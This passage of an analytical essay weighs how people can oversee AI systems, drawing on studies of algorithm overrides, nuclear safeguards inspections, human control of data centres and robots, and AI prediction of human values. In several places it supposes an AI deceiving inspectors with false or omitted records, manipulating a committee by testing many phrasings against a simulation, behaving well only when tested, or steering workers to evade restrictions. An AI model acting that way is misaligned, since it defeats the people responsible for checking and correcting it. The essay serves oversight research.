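People who have extra information may not use it well. The best-known studies of people overruling algorithms are partly dated, because they involve simple scoring systems or early image classifiers rather than language models, but they are still useful for understanding how people use what they know.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large American city, who decided 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm estimated the risk that a defendant would be arrested again or miss a court date, and recommended release or detention. Judges overruled it in 18% of cases, including more than half of those where it recommended detention.

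Nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have misbehaved if released. But the court assigned judges to cases almost at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could use the lenient judges' results to help estimate what would have happened if strict judges had released the people they detained. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge did not look worse simply for releasing more people.

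On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% beat it. Nearly 70% would have done better by overruling it at random. The judges who beat the algorithm had about as much experience as the others, although far fewer had worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had committed a serious violent offence while on release.

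The better judges seem to have used extra information. The researchers built a second algorithm that copied how these judges responded to the original algorithm's inputs, and the judges outperformed it. But most judges made up their minds before the hearing, from a written report that included the charges, the defendant's housing situation and any concerns a court officer had raised. A language model could therefore have read much of the information that the judges had and the algorithm lacked.

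Hiring managers had a similar record. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) followed 15 firms that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs, which rated applicants green, yellow or red. The 445 managers could still hire whomever they liked. Managers who made more exceptions, hiring a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one, hired people who left sooner. An increase of one standard deviation in exceptions was associated with 6–7% shorter employment. When managers hired a red applicant first and a green one from the same pool later, the green one stayed about 14% longer. The researchers found no sign that the people hired as exceptions were more productive while they stayed.

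The firms cared about turnover because the median worker left after 99 days. The researchers had no data on job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have occurred because a green applicant turned the job down. They also warn that managers' knowledge may be more useful in complex jobs, or where managers work with the people they hire.

Child-welfare call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were better at spotting risk scores that were too low than scores that were too high. They decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate, with the help of a score from 1 to 20. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined how they responded in 11,802 cases after a software fault made some scores wrong. Among cases that showed a score of 11 to 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, but only about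 30% of the others. After investigating, social workers opened a case for more than half of the underestimated group, compared with 15% of the rest.

The screeners could listen to the call and look up the family's records themselves, and they had learned the job before the score existed. The researchers doubt that newer staff would do as well. They also suspect that showing screeners the score's inputs might have made them less likely to check the original records. However, the study defines an error as a score that differs from the one the algorithm should have given. It therefore shows that people with their own access to the evidence can catch a malfunction, which is valuable for oversight, but it does not show that they know more than an algorithm that works properly.

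### Why most overrides fail

A fact has to be strong to justify overruling a good prediction. Bayes' rule says how strong. Let *p* be the AI's estimate of the risk and *t* the level of risk at which the decision should change. A fact that raises the risk justifies an override only if it is at least

[*t* / (1 − *t*)] ÷ [*p* / (1 − *p*)]

times as likely to turn up when the danger is real as when it isn't. If the AI puts the risk at 30% and the decision should change at 50%, the fact must be 2.3 times as likely. The nurse's worry in the earlier example was only 1.8 times as likely among patients who became ill, so it was real information but too weak to change the decision. If a well-calibrated AI puts the risk at 1%, the fact must be 99 times as likely. Local knowledge that strong exists, such as having seen the patient collapse, but it is rare.

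People also count the same evidence twice. A judge who raises an algorithm's risk estimate because of a long criminal record is counting something the algorithm has already included. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found this mistake among 227 professional radiologists, who estimated the probability of disease from old chest X-rays. Depending on the round, they also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither.

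The patient's history, which included vital signs and laboratory results, brought the radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the verdict of five senior specialists. The AI's predictions did not help on average, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, even though both came from the same X-ray. As a result, the predictions helped when the AI was confident but made the radiologists' estimates worse when it was uncertain. The researchers conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, unless training can correct these mistakes.

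People sometimes override an AI's recommendations for reasons unrelated to what they know. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) found that workers followed an AI's recommendations less often when their reliance on it was public. Other overrides come from bias, as with the bail judges who gave weight to race.

An organisation could respond by letting only its best people overrule the AI, but it would need a record of each person's results to identify them. The bail study had about 600 cases per judge, and someone who watches an AI for rare, serious failures might not see that many failures in a lifetime. Organisations could probably copy the conditions in Allegheny County more easily, by giving overseers separate access to the original evidence and some practice at judging without the AI.

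### What language models change

Much of the extra information people had in these studies was already in writing, or could easily have been. The radiologists' advantage came from patients' files, which developers had found hard to use for training because of privacy law and practical obstacles. The bail judges had a report, and the call screeners had a phone call and a county database. A current model could read or listen to nearly all of this if someone gave it access. The studies show that people know more than an algorithm with a few fixed inputs, but they would lose much of that advantage over a language model with the same access.

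There is still little field evidence on language models. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in August 2024 at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. An AI agent handled some of the standard requests by itself, and people could step in. Service became faster and its quality did not change materially. But the experiment measured the effect of introducing the agent together with its human backup. To find out whether the workers knew anything that the agent didn't, researchers would have to compare similar chats with and without human intervention.

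Economists have begun to ask whether AI undermines Hayek's conclusion. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and find early evidence largely consistent with this. Avi Goldfarb explains in a comment on their work, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, that AI lets headquarters process far more information and obtain tacit knowledge that used to be available only through local people, so it has less reason to leave decisions to the branch. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that some choices and conditions could still favour local control.

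### How long the advantage could last

Personal agents, meaning AI systems that act for someone using their mail, calendar and accounts, could absorb recorded context very quickly. An agent with a long memory also picks up things its user mentions in passing and would never have put in a database. The human advantage in knowing facts already in digital form lasts only until someone gives an agent access to them, so it could end within months in an office that adopts such agents.

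People will keep their advantage longer on facts that change. Suppose a fact changes at random times, on average once every *T* days, and news of each change takes *d* days to reach the AI. The AI's information is then out of date a fraction 1 − e^(−*d*/*T*) of the time. For a home address that changes every seven years and takes a month to update, this is about 1%. For a patient whose condition changes every two days and whose chart is a day behind, it is 39%. Updating the chart every hour cuts that to about 2%. A more intelligent AI can sometimes predict the change, but otherwise only faster recording helps. How soon people lose this advantage therefore depends more on sensors, and on whether anyone is there to look, than on progress in AI models.

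Hayek's problem of dispersed knowledge would partly remain even if a million people each had an agent with information about their circumstances. A hospital's AI would not have the information held by a patient's personal agent unless the patient or the agent shared it. People have reasons to refuse, especially if the information could lose them a job or an insurance policy. The law can protect their right to refuse, but it cannot stop an AI from correctly inferring what they withhold. For example, an AI with access to someone's messages may work out that they are about to resign before they have told anyone.

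Tacit skill is probably the least secure of the three. Programmers couldn't automate it because nobody could state the rules, but a learning system needs only enough recorded examples and outcomes. The human advantage could last much longer where cases are rare or the important cues aren't recorded.

Even when local knowledge is durable, the person who has it does not always need to make the decision. Hayek wrote that others could use such knowledge with its owner's "active coöperation", which might mean only answering questions. If a nurse can tell the AI what the patient said, and the AI then makes a better decision than she would, she is needed to supply information but not to oversee the AI. She becomes an overseer if she can use what she knows to contradict the AI and stop it. An oversight scheme that depends on local knowledge should therefore let people check an AI's claims against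 facts they learned independently, and should not route all of those facts through the AI first.

An experiment could show whether people on the spot were losing this advantage. Researchers would compare three arrangements on similar cases: the AI decides using all the data it can normally reach, the same AI decides after a person on the spot has also told it everything they think relevant, and the person decides with the AI's advice. If the AI did as well without the person as in the other two arrangements, local knowledge would no longer be improving the decisions. If the AI informed by the person did as well as the person advised by the AI, and both did better than the AI alone, people would still be useful as informants, but their judgement would not be improving the result. Benchmark scores cannot replace this experiment. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points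 out that an AI can become more accurate just by getting better at what the person already knew, so a higher score does not show how much only the person knows.

Researchers would also have to repeat the experiment, with enough cases each time, whenever the AI gained access to new data. When Alur and colleagues ran their test on only 100 pairs of patients, the result fell just short of statistical significance. With 500 pairs from the same hospitals, the evidence that the doctors knew something extra was overwhelming.

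## What physical presence adds

Besides reporting what they already know, someone at the scene can check claims and take physical control. Checking means comparing a claim with the world by looking, touching or testing. Physical control means being able to switch off, lock up, move or repair the machines that an AI system runs on or directs. People can have either advantage without the other. A visitor with a radiation meter can check a reactor but not stop it, and an electrician can cut the power to a data centre without knowing what it is computing.

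### What nuclear inspectors learn on site

Nuclear safeguards are a good model for checking a stronger AI because the party under inspection knows more about its facilities than the inspectors do, keeps the records, and may be lying. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states declare their nuclear material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that none of it is going into weapons. In 2024 the IAEA made more than 3,000 checks in the field at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

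Foro Nuclear's *The work of nuclear safeguards inspectors* describes how inspectors count the spent fuel in a cooling pool and compare the result with the register. They check the seals they left on their last visit for tampering. They also collect dust from surfaces and send it, without naming the site, to laboratories that test it for traces of nuclear material.

Much of the monitoring between inspectors' visits is automated. According to the IAEA, cameras and radiation detectors can record an operation that takes weeks, such as refuelling a reactor, so that no inspector has to stay for it. This gives the Agency "continuity of knowledge", which means that once inspectors have counted the material, they can rely on the count for as long as the recordings and seals show that nobody has moved it.

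Remote monitoring cannot correct a count that was wrong to begin with, and the IAEA has no cameras or seals at a site that nobody has told it about. In 2019 and 2020, inspectors visited three locations that Iran had not declared, and the IAEA found man-made uranium particles at all of them. A satellite may photograph such a site, but it cannot collect dust samples there. Glaser and Niemeyer (2021), in *Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Without Onsite Access*, expect satellite images and remote sensors to make verification more robust and perhaps cheaper, but they present recent advances in remote monitoring as a complement to inspections.

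Iran also shows how easily inspectors can lose this advantage, because physical presence requires access and the party under inspection can often refuse it. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that, as of November 2026, Iran had not let inspectors into the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. A year earlier, the IAEA (2025) had warned that the longer it could not verify Iran's declared material, the greater the risk that it could give no assurance about that material.

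### What the inspectors missed

Inspectors with access can still miss a great deal. Before the Gulf War, inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities. When they returned after the war, they found that Iraq had built a complete second set of facilities for producing nuclear material close to the declared ones.

Findlay (2021), in *Transforming IAEA Safeguards Culture*, puts much of the blame on the Agency's habits. The rules had allowed for a wider search. Pursuit's *Fixing the blind spot in nuclear inspections* (2022) explains that negotiators in the early 1970s rejected a South African proposal to limit safeguards to declared material, because a cheat could leave things out of the declaration. Yet the Agency's first head of safeguards recalled that looking for secret activities was "out of the question". Findlay also recounts that Roger Howsley, a British newcomer to the field,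 asked why safeguards covered only declared material, since nobody would choose that material for a bomb. His boss tapped him on the head and said he would understand eventually.

Inspectors had little training in those years, and the Agency did not let them use press reports or intelligence in their assessments. Inspectors gave Iraq no extra scrutiny even though Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, which it suspected was part of a weapons programme. The Agency now uses satellite images and dust sampling, and checks whether a declaration is complete as well as correct.

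People checking an AI's reports would face the same problem. Suppose an AI manages 100 warehouses and gives false stock figures for five of them. An inspector who visits 20 at random and recognises every false figure has a 68% chance of finding at least one. Like the auditor's secret stock count, random visits work even against an AI more intelligent than the inspector, provided it cannot predict them. But the inspector could visit all 100 and still miss a warehouse that the AI had left off the list. Finding it would take another source, such as electricity bills or satellite images.

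The inspector can be a person or a robot, as long as the AI under inspection does not control it. Robots already inspect underwater pipelines, boilers and mine shafts, and a robot could collect dust samples. A capable AI might break into a robot's software and alter its readings, whereas it would have to deceive, bribe or threaten a person. People can be compromised too, but that requires a different kind of attack, so it makes sense to use both human and robot inspectors.

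### Who keeps the machines running

People help make the chips that AI systems run on, maintain the buildings that house them, and operate the plants that supply their electricity. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, and Timothy Lee, a journalist, debate when AI could become self-sufficient, meaning it could maintain and expand itself even if everyone died. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees.

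Lee expects machines to do 99% of many jobs but still need people for the last 1%. Those people have to be in the right place, such as a mine in Chile or a crawl space full of cables, and some also have rare skills. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left only the equipment and textbooks, Lee thinks restarting the factories could take decades.

People could use this dependence quickly or slowly. A few people can cut the power to a data centre in minutes, but the AI may have copies elsewhere. Refusing to make chips or repair equipment would eventually affect every copy, but it would take many more people, and existing machines would keep running in the meantime. The dependence also gives some protection against the worst case, because an AI that killed everyone would lose the workers who maintain it. Cotra thinks an AI would probably have to be self-sufficient to cause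 human extinction. But an AI that depends on people could keep them alive without letting them correct it.

### When the workers take orders from AI

Cotra describes a future in which unskilled people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do. Lee hopes people would not put up with this, but thinks it could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace human workers at a reasonable cost. Employers would have a reason to try it. *The industrial explosion*, a forum essay, estimates that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years by making workers about twice as productive, running organisations about three times as well and roughly doubling the number of manual workers.

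People who follow an AI's instructions without knowing their purpose would do the physical work without overseeing anything. A technician instructed through an earpiece to replace a cable cannot tell whether she is restoring a hospital's records or helping an AI get around a restriction. If the AI also controls her pay, she may lose her job for refusing, and someone else will replace the cable.

Refusing together is harder than it may seem. If *P* people are able to do the work that keeps AI running, and *N* of them are enough, a refusal stops the work only if more than this share of them join in:

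1 − *N*/*P*

Suppose 100 million people can do the physical work AI needs. If it needs 20 million of them, a refusal leaves it short of workers only if more than 80% take part. If it needs one million, more than 99% have to refuse, and if it needs 10,000, more than 99.99% do. Robots weaken the workers' position by reducing the number of people AI needs. Instructions given through earpieces weaken it by increasing the number who can do the work, because an unskilled person with good instructions can do some of a specialist's work. AI could therefore make a general refusal much less effective before robots had replaced anyone. Cotra worries that once AI needs only hundreds or thousands of people, it could find enough who were willing or force enough who were not.

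The objection is therefore strong against relying on workers in general to stop an AI. It is weaker against giving a few people that specific job, if other people pay them and their instructions do not pass through the AI. They would need conditions for acting that they could check without understanding the AI's work. For example, they might cut the power if a meter showed more electricity use than the agreed limit, if they found servers missing from the inventory, or if someone turned an inspector away. This would not stop an AI that did harm without triggering any of these conditions.

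### What robots can do in 2026

Robots are much better at moving around than at handling things. *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), found that robots were already delivering food, hauling ore and inspecting remote equipment with little human help. A ten-centimetre error rarely matters when a robot is crossing a room, but it does when the robot is picking up a glass. Warehouse robots picked goods of many shapes with over 99% reliability, according to roboticists, partly because companies can design a warehouse around its robots.

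Precise work in cramped or changing surroundings was much harder for robots. As of February 2026, the researchers knew of no robot that had attempted to connect all the cables inside a PC case. But one had plugged and unplugged cables at the front of a computer, and the battery maker CATL claimed that humanoid robots inserted connectors into battery packs with 99% reliability. A data centre is a controlled building full of standard parts, so it may be able to run without people long before a mine or a power line can.

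Humanoid robots do well in factories when the task is narrow. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports that a sewing robot had a 97% success rate at separating pieces of one type of fabric, and that another robot completed 2,283 tasks in an eight-hour trial without an error. But the head of the company behind the sewing robot said that humanoids still could not run a whole production process without people. Small error rates add up over a long job, so a robot that succeeds at each step 97% of the time will complete ten steps in a row only 74% of the time.

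The robot maker Figure ran the best recent test in unfamiliar places. Its humanoids tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes they had never entered, and completed 56% of their trials, according to Salvador (2026) in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. A version that had not first learned from a large dataset of human behaviour completed 9%. A trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*.

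This is clear progress since February, when Rivière and Denain found that few robots had shown they could cope with new surroundings. But Figure had trained its robots on the same three chores elsewhere, so the test covered new places and objects, not new jobs. *MIT Technology Review Reports Humanoid Robot Hype Outpaces Lab Reality* (2026) says that even the most advanced systems are very likely to fail at anything outside their training data. It mentions one hint of improvement, a robot that nearly loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer without having trained for it.

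There are still few humanoid robots, and many of them do not do work that AI depends on. Counterpoint Research counted more than 38,000 shipped in the first nine months of 2026, according to the trade site HumanoidMegaHub, with most of the recent growth coming from theme parks, shops and other public venues. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) puts production for all of 2025 at about 16,000, less than half as many. Industrial robots are far more numerous, with five million in 2025 according to Salvador, but most of them repeat scripted movements.

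### Fast and slow forecasts

The fastest forecasts assume that very capable AI arrives first and then solves the problems of robotics. Examples are *The industrial explosion*, AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, and a comment on the forum post *Once robots can do physical jobs*. Denain and Rivière set aside both superintelligence and robots that build robots. Lee expects the physical work to remain slow even if AI becomes smart enough to direct it.

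| Source | Forecast | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Comment on *Once robots can do physical jobs* | A billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence | Superintelligence overcomes most bottlenecks |
| *The industrial explosion* | Robot numbers double about once a year | AI does all the cognitive work, using today's physical technology |
| AI Frontiers | Physical output doubles roughly every year | AI that can do cognitive work can also do physical work cheaply |
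| Denain and Rivière | 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, and 5–10 million is plausible | Robots become very useful and demand surges at the end of 2027 |
| Cotra | Self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years | AI becomes much more intelligent while companies automate physical work |
| Lee | Less than a 10% chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years, with a median of 50 | Durable, cheap robots take decades to develop and produce |

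For comparison, the last doubling of the world's robots took six years, according to *The industrial explosion*.

Limited manufacturing capacity would probably delay robots by years, not decades. Denain and Rivière find that the tightest limit is the supply of precision gears for robot joints. If no other industry used these gears, current production would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times the number made in 2025. A new robot factory could take as little as six to nine months to build in China, and two years or more in most Western countries.

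The larger uncertainty is when robots will be useful enough for anyone to want millions of them. A co-founder of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot expects a breakthrough comparable to GPT-3.5 within three to five years (Ang, 2026, *Humanoids will have their 'GPT-3.5' moment within 5 years*). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in January that humanoids would match human ability this year, which is hard to reconcile with a 56% success rate at household chores. Both men have a commercial interest in optimistic forecasts, since AgiBot sells robots and Nvidia supplies the industry.

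Cotra thinks cognitive abilities are mainly what limits robots, so better AI could make existing bodies much more useful. Lee thinks the bodies are also a serious problem, especially their hands, energy use and need for repairs. Six years ago he expected simple delivery robots to be everywhere soon, and they still are not. Durability matters because the size of a steady fleet is annual production multiplied by how many years each robot lasts. Ten million robots a year would maintain a fleet of 100 million if each lasted ten years, but only about 190,000 if each lasted a week.

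People could lose physical control of a particular data centre before AI systems become self-sufficient, because the owner could send staff home once the site ran well enough without them. That could happen at some sites within a few years, even if Lee is right about the whole economy. But a person can cut the power just as easily when a robot can do it too, so owners could choose to keep this form of control for much longer by paying people to stay on site and keeping AI systems and their robots away from the switches.

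### What to measure

Researchers could test whether people still have an advantage in on-site inspection by planting false stock counts, hidden equipment and unlisted servers at real sites. They would then send in human inspectors and, separately, robots that the AI under inspection did not control. If the robots found as many of the problems as the people did, including those at unlisted places, human presence would no longer make the checks more accurate.

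Tracking physical control requires other measurements. Cotra wants researchers to map who does what in producing chips and power, then track how many people AI still depends on. Lee would watch how many humanoid robots there are, what they cost and how easily they can be repaired. He expects specialised machines to leave a small but essential role for people, so rapid growth in robots that can take over a whole job would change his mind.

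Researchers could also test how long a data centre and its power supply can run with nobody on site, and how often robots succeed at repairs they have never practised. These tests would have to count remote human help. For example, 1X lets owners of its NEO home robot schedule a remote expert to supervise difficult tasks. People could no longer restrain AI by withholding their labour if data centres, power plants and chip factories could all run for a year without human workers, on site or remote, and robots could repair both the equipment and each other.

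## Whether people must be asked about their own values

Robots may replace people at inspections and repairs, but it is harder to see how anything could replace people in saying what they want. Jain and colleagues argue that people are, by definition, more accurate than AI about human preferences. If they are right, this advantage would last however capable AI became. An online debate about their argument shows that it combines several claims, and that an AI that predicted people very well would undermine only some of them.

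### The exchange between Bridgers and Steiner

In December 2024, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues summarised their research on the Alignment Forum, a website where AI safety researchers discuss their work. Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments that calling people accurate by definition works only for easy questions. On hard ones, people give different answers in different contexts. They may even answer a question and then, when asked about their answer, say that another way of deciding, perhaps an AI's, would be better. If people were always accurate, both their first answer and their later judgment of it would have to be right.

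Sophie Bridgers, who replied for the team, accepted that "accuracy" might be a misleading word. People who are rushed or have poor incentives can be wrong about their own values and about what those values imply. But she argued that nothing is a human value unless people hold it. If nobody would endorse an AI's action even under the best conditions for reflection, the action is not in line with human values. People are therefore the source of information about human values, even if that information is hard to get.

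For example, Bridgers described how people might write a constitution for an AI. Carefully chosen people would debate a series of questions, and the AI would turn their answers into a draft, with examples of how it would then act. The people would criticise the draft, and the AI could point out criticisms that contradicted what they had said before.

Steiner agreed that people are the source, but he thought trying to make them more accurate would fail. People are inconsistent even in neutral settings, and their conclusions can depend on what they happen to have read. Snap judgements might also be an important part of being human, and not just errors to correct. He would rather have AI learn an account of human values that allows for inconsistency and disagreement.

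Steiner then argued that the committee would not need to meet. He described a committee reviewing an AI's proposal as "a physical system that can be predicted". An AI that accurately predicted the committee's verdict could use the prediction as feedback, and a real meeting would add nothing. He also thought a real meeting would be easier to manipulate than a prediction built into the AI's decision-making.

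Bridgers asked how anyone would know the predictions were accurate. Someone would have to compare them with what people say, and keep doing so because values change and AI systems can drift. An AI that could tell when it was being tested might predict honestly only during tests. She accepted that good results could justify asking people less often. Her argument was mainly about training, evaluation and monitoring, not about consulting people before every decision.

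Steiner's argument about manipulation is weaker than his argument about prediction. An AI can put a proposal to a simulated committee thousands of times in different words and keep whichever version wins approval. If a bad proposal has a 1% chance of approval each time, and the attempts are independent, at least one of 1,000 attempts will almost certainly succeed. A real committee would not sit through 1,000 versions, but an AI with an accurate simulation could use it to find the most persuasive version and show the real committee only that one. Accurate prediction therefore makes both the simulated and the real committee easier to manipulate, unless the system that writes the proposals has no access to the simulation.

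### Three claims about people and their values

The view that people must be asked about their values can rest on any of these claims:

- **Self-knowledge:** people know their own values better than anyone or anything else does.
- **Value authority:** people are the source of what counts as acting on their values.
- **Say-so:** a person's actual answer has a force that a correct prediction of it lacks.

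Suppose a man plans to sell his house and retire to the seaside. His daughter correctly expects him to be miserable there because he cares more about his friends than he realises. He lacks self-knowledge, but he still has value authority, because his daughter is right only if her prediction matches what he values. His say-so matters too, because she needs his permission to cancel the sale even though she is right.

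Steiner accepts value authority but denies that people will always know themselves better than AI does, and he does not discuss say-so. Bridgers relies mainly on value authority and on the need to check what an AI has learned. Value authority determines what a prediction has to match, but does not by itself require anyone to ask people. If self-knowledge were the only reason to ask them, that reason would disappear once AI could predict them better than they could predict themselves.

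This matters for AI safety because some proposals would have an AI accept correction on the grounds that it is unsure what people want. Steiner warns that no scheme can count on AI remaining ignorant of human behaviour. An AI that defers to people only because it needs their information has no reason to defer once it has that information.

### How well AI predicts individual people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, simulated 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours about their life and opinions. Participants also answered surveys and played economic games for real money, then repeated the questions and games two weeks later. The researchers gave a language model each person's interview and survey answers, leaving out the questions it had to predict, and told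 it to answer as that person would. The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5. It gives these results for 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes:

| Method of prediction | Share of answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| AI with demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| AI with the interview | 69.4% |
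| AI with the interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

Researchers often divide a simulation's accuracy by people's consistency with themselves, a method that *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes. On this measure, the best simulation in the table scores 92%, while always giving the most common answer scores 75% without using any information about the individual.

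An AI could also predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them. Suppose someone answers yes to a question 90% of the time and no 10% of the time, depending on their mood. Their previous answer will match their next one 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but an AI that always predicts yes will be right 90% of the time.

The simulations were much worse at predicting what people did with money. In games that tested generosity and trust, the simulation with the most information had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for predicting the sample average for everyone and 0.21 for using people's own choices two weeks later. The simulated people acted too much like people trying to maximise their earnings. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how they act on them.

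Other tests have used "digital twins", which are simulations of particular people based on detailed data about them. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects that included hiring algorithms, privacy and luxury goods. Each twin was built from its human counterpart's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The twins scored 0.748 on a measure where 1 is perfect and random answers score 0.629. Twins built from only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and a model with no personal information scored 0.734. Detailed data helped more with ranking people, but the correlation between twins' and people's answers was still weak, averaging 0.20, compared with 0.15 for the demographic twins.

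Peng and colleagues' results may differ from those of Park and colleagues partly because the questions were different. The General Social Survey asks about familiar subjects, but Peng and colleagues included scenarios that were new to both the participants and the twins. Park and colleagues also used a newer model. When they repeated one of the earlier tests, their best simulation matched the real person more often than it matched a simulation with no personal information, while the demographic simulation did the opposite.

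A digital twin can also predict people's average answers well but fail to predict how individuals differ. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, reconstructed 12 behavioural experiments. In one on framing, a change of wording shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' by 0.94. But within each version of the question, the correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they modelled was only 0.003, so the twins gave almost no information about who would differ from the average. The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028. In a separate test about political parties, where personal information should have helped more, replacing GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-5.4 raised the average correlation only from 0.19 to 0.22. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly warns that low average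 error on personality questionnaires does not show that a model has captured the individual.

Steiner's committee would therefore be hard to predict if its verdict depended on a few particular members. The average of a large group is easier to predict, but Peng and colleagues calculate that a survey of about ten real people would have estimated the average answer roughly as well as the twins did. For many questions about what a population wants, a small survey is still a cheap way to check or replace the prediction.

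AI does better at giving moral advice. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared GPT-4's answers to 20 dilemmas with those of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. The judges were members of the public, business students, and an expert panel of academics and clergy. Without knowing the source, they preferred the AI's advice 57% of the time. The expert panel preferred it 55.5% of the time, but was too small to rule out chance.

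GPT-4 is far behind today's models, so AI advice has probably improved since. But the judges said which advice was more useful, not whether it matched the values of the person who asked for it. A model can also give good advice while making different choices from people. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that models and people differ systematically in deciding which patient should receive a transplant.

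### Patients who cannot be asked

Doctors face something like Steiner's problem when a patient is unconscious or has severe dementia. They usually ask a surrogate, such as a relative, to make the decision the patient would have made. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reported on 16 studies in which patients and surrogates answered the same hypothetical questions separately. Among 2,595 pairs, surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly about 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them.

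The researchers then tried a crude rule, which predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate. On a set of mostly easier scenarios, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data on 1,811 Swiss participants to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. Its best model was right up to 70.6% of the time, and even its simplest model did better than the participants' partners.

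These results show that people who know a patient well may not know the patient's wishes. They do not show that a machine knows those wishes better than the patient does, because the patient's own answers are the standard. The results also come from hypothetical questions. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) want to build predictors from patients' own writings and records, but they admit in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that nobody can fully verify a prediction about someone who can no longer answer. The patient may die without ever answering, or recover after an illness that may have changed what they want. Researchers can at best test a predictor on people who can answer and assume that it works as well on those who cannot.

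### A predictor that is right 98% of the time

Even a predictor far better than any of these would leave a good deal of asking to do. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions for its users and correctly predicts what they would want in 9,800 of them. Most decisions are familiar, such as which bills to pay, but 500 involve something new, such as whether to let another company's AI negotiate for the user. The AI's errors are concentrated there:

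| Situation | Decisions | Wrong predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 9,500 | 50 | 99.5% |
| New | 500 | 150 | 70% |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 98% |

If the AI asks its users about all 500 new situations and they always know what they want, errors fall from 200 to 50. If they are right 90% of the time, 100 errors remain. If they are right only 70% of the time, asking does not reduce errors.

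The AI also has to recognise which situations are new. If it recognises 80% of them and mistakes 5% of the familiar ones for new, it asks 875 questions, more than half of them unnecessary. Even if every reply is right, about 78 errors remain, 30 of them in new situations it failed to recognise.

People also have to test the predictor, and an ordinary test could easily miss the problem. A random sample of 300 decisions would contain about six errors, consistent with the advertised 98% accuracy, but it would include only about 15 new situations. Testers would need about 320 new situations to estimate accuracy in them to within five percentage points. A random sample would have to contain about 6,400 decisions to include that many, so testers would do better to look for new situations deliberately.

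The 98% figure also depends on how often new situations arise. If their share rose from 5% to 20%, overall accuracy would drop to about 94% even if the predictor stayed the same. AI is likely to create many such situations. A mistake about a new technology could also affect everyone who used the same AI, whereas people who misjudge their own wishes do not all make the same mistake.

Asking people about only 5% of decisions may be optimistic for now. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), digital twins answered survey questions for paid participants and referred a question to the person when the model's confidence was 75% or lower. They referred 48.9% of the questions. A better model would refer fewer, but confidence scores can fail to flag new situations, as they failed to flag confident mistakes in the routing experiments.

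### What consent adds to a correct prediction

All this concerns getting the right answer. Consent is a good test of whether a person's say-so matters even when the prediction is right.

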